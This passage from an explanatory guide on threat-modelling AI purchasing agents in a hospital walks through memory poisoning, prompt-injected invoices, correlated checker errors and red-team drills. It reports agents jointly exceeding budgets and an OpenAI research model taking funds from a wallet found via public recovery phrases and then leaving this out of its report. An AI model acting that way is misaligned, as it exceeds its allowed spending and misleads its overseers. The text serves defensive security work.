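The earliest control is to keep approval rules out of the shared memory. The rules should be in a file that only the finance manager can edit, and the mail agent should be able to save only certain facts about a supplier, such as its address and delivery days. To reveal the attack, a log should record which memory entries were in the purchasing agent's context for each approval. An investigator could then trace the approval to the note and the note to the welcome pack.

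The audit agent might miss these payments because it reads the same shared memory. *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) includes a test in which an agent checks invoices for fraud and a planted note attributes mismatched account numbers to a bank migration. The attack succeeds if the agent drops genuine findings from its report. The hospital's audit agent should therefore compare payments with orders, delivery notes and the finance manager's rules, and have no access to the shared memory.

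### An agent that exceeds its mandate with no attacker

The finance manager tells the agents to keep a ward supplied with gloves. The ward's budget is €10,000 a month, and an agent may spend up to €5,000 at a time without asking. When deliveries run late, the purchasing agent places two orders of €4,500 with different suppliers, and the payments agent pays three express-delivery charges of €800. Each payment is within the €5,000 limit, but the total of €11,400 exceeds the monthly budget.

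The path begins with a legitimate request and contains no hostile text. It persists because the request is standing and because an agent may save the split order to memory as a method that worked. The hospital loses control when a payment takes the total past €10,000. The harm here is some overspending and spare gloves, but the same pattern with scanners or building work would be expensive.

*EAIR* (2026) found this pattern in a simulated customer-service business. Agents could each approve payments of up to $20, with a cap of $40 per quarter. Payments exceeded the cap in 48 of 60 runs across ten models, and in 47 of those, several agents made individually permitted payments that together exceeded it. The agents had access to the cap, so telling agents the budget isn't enough. This kind of combined overspending occurred in 21 of 30 runs under weaker pressure to meet targets and 26 of 30 under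 stronger pressure, a difference that could be chance. The stronger pressure did not improve performance on the service targets.

The earliest control is a running total kept by ordinary software. Every agent must reserve money from it before ordering or paying. *SARC* (2026) simulated purchasing with limits of this kind. It required approval for orders above €50,000, a review of first-time suppliers, and a slowdown once spending over 24 hours reached €475,000. With that simulation's order sizes and share of new suppliers, a person would have to look at about 158 of every 1,000 orders, and reviewers who see that many may stop reading them. Schneider suggests tightening the process automatically once people approve more than 95 per cent of requests.

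The bank's payment records, added up by ward, would reveal the overspending, but an agent's report on its own work might not. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s agent ran out of crypto while completing a task*, an OpenAI research model needed to pay fees on a test network in June 2026 but had no funds. It searched 362 addresses linked to publicly known recovery phrases, found a wallet that held enough and paid from it. The currency had no real value, but the agent left the episode out of its final report, and OpenAI discovered it three months later. Mint reports that METR's database held 44 cases by May 2026 in which agents clearly acted against their users' intent, so a threat model that lists only attackers is incomplete.

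### Estimating the chance that an attack succeeds

All the probabilities in this calculation are illustrative. Suppose the hospital has not yet introduced the fixed form, and a fraudster sends invoices with a new account number. The mail agent passes the number on in 20 per cent of attempts. When it does, the purchasing agent updates the record half the time. When that happens, the payment goes out 30 per cent of the time. The chance that one attempt succeeds is

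$$0.2 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.03.$$

Each probability must refer only to the attempts that got through the stage before it. Chen and colleagues measured memory poisoning this way and found that 59.6 per cent of the planted memories that persisted caused the harmful result. Multiplying this by the persistence rate reported earlier gives almost exactly the rate they measured for the whole attack.

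The hospital then adds a checking agent that reviews each payment and stops nine out of ten of the fraudulent ones that would have gone out. The last probability falls from 0.3 to 0.03 and the whole path to 0.3 per cent. This assumes that the checker's mistakes have nothing to do with the payments agent's. Suppose instead that in 5 per cent of the attempts that reach this stage, the same input fools both agents, and that the remaining 95 per cent behave as before. The chance for the last stage becomes

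$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.03 = 0.0785,$$

and for the whole path about 0.8 per cent.

| Case | Chance at the last stage | Chance for the whole path | Expected successes in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 30% | 3% | 30 |
| Checker with independent mistakes | 3% | 0.3% | 3 |
| Checker that shares some of the agent's mistakes | 7.9% | 0.8% | 8 |

Nearly two-thirds of the remaining risk now comes from inputs that fool both agents. Halving these shared mistakes would reduce the chance of an attack succeeding along the whole path to 0.54 per cent, while halving the checker's other mistakes would reduce it only to 0.64 per cent. By the formula for repeated attempts given earlier, 200 independent tries would succeed at least once 45 per cent of the time with the independent checker and 79 per cent of the time with the checker that shares mistakes with the first agent.

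### Why two controls on one model are not independent

Two agents that run on the same model have the same training, so wording that misleads one is likely to mislead the other. At the hospital, they may also read the same documents and shared memory. If an update from the provider introduces a weakness in the model, both agents will have it on the same day.

Choosing a checker from another company helps less than one might expect. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI judge which of two answers was better. Each model was right 91 to 93 per cent of the time, but the models made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. At that rate, two judges that are each wrong 8 per cent of the time would both be wrong about 5 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent if they were independent. The judges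 were not checking payments and nobody was trying to fool them, but the result makes the illustrative 5 per cent look reasonable.

Hossain and colleagues use a standard formula to work out how many independent judges a panel is worth. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

The three models had a correlation of 0.56, so they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Ten judges built from smaller open-weight models had a correlation of 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5. Correlation may increase as models improve, because *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, though some of the answers may have been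 in some models' training data.

Attackers can also exploit this similarity. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), prompt injections that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5 per cent of the time on average, compared with 39.1 per cent for those that worked on DeepSeek-R1, a less robust model. A small, cheap checker may therefore be a poor defence against an attacker who has already fooled a stronger agent. But Hossain and colleagues found that small and large models make few of the same mistakes when not under attack, so such a checker may still be useful for catching accidental errors.

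Controls are more likely to be independent if they would fail for different reasons. The fixed form has no field for a bank account, and the phone call goes to a number the fraudster did not supply, so neither depends on how a model reads a document. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* also lists among its lessons that controls must be "robust and independent of one another".

### Are the scores worth calculating?

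There is good reason to doubt scores like these, because the team guessed all three probabilities and errors in the guesses multiply. If each guess could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true figure could be anything from 0.4 to 24 per cent, not 3 per cent. Published rates may not help, because they come from other systems. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study of memory poisoning in which the success rate of the whole attack depended strongly on the model and the memory software. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that gaps in current evaluation methods make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

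Attackers also react to controls, so their chance of success changes once the hospital acts on an estimate of it. A precise figure can also do harm if a manager sees 0.3 per cent in a report and approves a system because of it.

A team mainly needs to decide which path to deal with first, which takes less precision than forecasting losses. Suppose the hospital expects 50 fraudulent invoices a year, each with a 3 per cent chance of success and a typical loss of €40,000. The expected loss is €60,000 a year. If overspending happens in half of all quarters and costs €3,000 each time, its expected loss is €6,000 a year. Even if each invoice's chance of success is really 0.4 per cent, the expected loss from invoices is still €8,000, so the hospital can fairly confidently deal with them first.

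The reply doesn't work when two paths have similar expected losses. If the planted memory has an expected loss of €50,000, nobody should claim that it matters less than the invoices. The team could then choose whichever is cheaper to fix, or favour a control that interrupts several paths. For example, ordinary software could block a payment unless finance staff have confirmed the account, there is a matching order and delivery note, and the budget has money left. This check would interrupt all three paths, and the team can see this without estimating any probability. The check must read those records from places the agents can't alter.

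The scores are most useful for comparing designs. In the checker example, a wide range of guesses would lead to the same conclusion, that shared mistakes limit what a second agent can add. A risk register should give a range and a reason for each guess, and test results should replace the guesses as they come in.

### Testing the threat model

In a red-team exercise, people play the adversary to find out whether the defences work. The hospital can run one on an isolated copy of the network with invented suppliers and a dummy bank. Testers should get only the access that the threat model gives each adversary, so the person playing the fraudster can only send email. They should record how far each attempt gets, because an overall success rate wouldn't show which control stopped each one.

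- For the invoice path, testers send genuine and fraudulent invoices that differ only in the account number, then repeat the exercise with the conversion service altering the text. They switch off one control at a time to see whether the next one holds.
- For the memory path, they follow the order that Wang and colleagues used. They plant the rule, delete the document, start a new session and send an ordinary invoice.
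- For the overspending path, they give the agents an honest task that is hard to complete within the budget. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) offers a useful design. It gives a purchasing agent the same request with and without an added message, such as a plea of urgency or a claim that a manager has approved an exception.

To measure shared mistakes, testers need to give the same fraudulent inputs to the payments agent and the checker and count how often both fail. Even if 60 inputs produce no shared failure, the true rate could still be almost 5 per cent, so a small test can't rule out shared mistakes. The agencies also warn that agents may behave differently during evaluation and that small changes in wording can affect the results. Testers should therefore vary the wording and make the test network look as ordinary as possible.

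The hospital should also rehearse a shutdown. A manager announces without warning that the purchasing agent is compromised, and staff follow the order described earlier, beginning with the bank and ending with orders that have no recorded outcome. They time how long it takes to block all further payments. The 30-minute limit that OpenAI set for severe alerts after the July intrusion is a reasonable target. Certification does not replace the drill, because Schneider found that the July 2026 version of AIUC-1, the standard for certifying agents, still did not require a kill switch.

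The recovery half of the drill starts with a copy of the shared memory that contains one planted rule and, say, 50 genuine notes. Staff remove the rule, by rollback or by hand, and count how many of the 50 genuine notes are left. Meanwhile, other staff try to order gloves by phone. If they can't, a manager will be reluctant to shut the agents down in a real attack.

### Changes that should reopen the threat model

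| Change | Example at the hospital | What to do again |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | A service that looks up stock levels for the purchasing agent | Redraw the diagram and trace what a false reply could lead to |
| New model | The provider replaces the model behind all four agents | Repeat the tests, including the count of shared mistakes |
| New permission | The payments agent may now issue refunds | Look again at the harm at the end of every path, and at the running total |
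| New connected agent | A supplier's own agent starts to send invoices directly | List what it may ask for, trace paths through it and add it to the shutdown drill |

Switching to a more capable model is still a reason to test again. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks against 19 models and found that greater capability did not by itself make a model robust to indirect prompt injection. Louck and colleagues found that resistance to their attacks did not follow the model's maker, price or capability. Changing the model may also make a warning in the agents' instructions stop working or start to interfere with ordinary tasks.

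The hospital makes some of these changes itself and can require a review before each one takes effect, as Leath and Huang do for changes to code. It may not hear about others, because the company behind the conversion service can rewrite its software overnight and a provider can update a hosted model without changing its name. The threat model therefore also needs an expiry date, perhaps three months away, after which the agents cannot make payments until somebody has reviewed the threat model.
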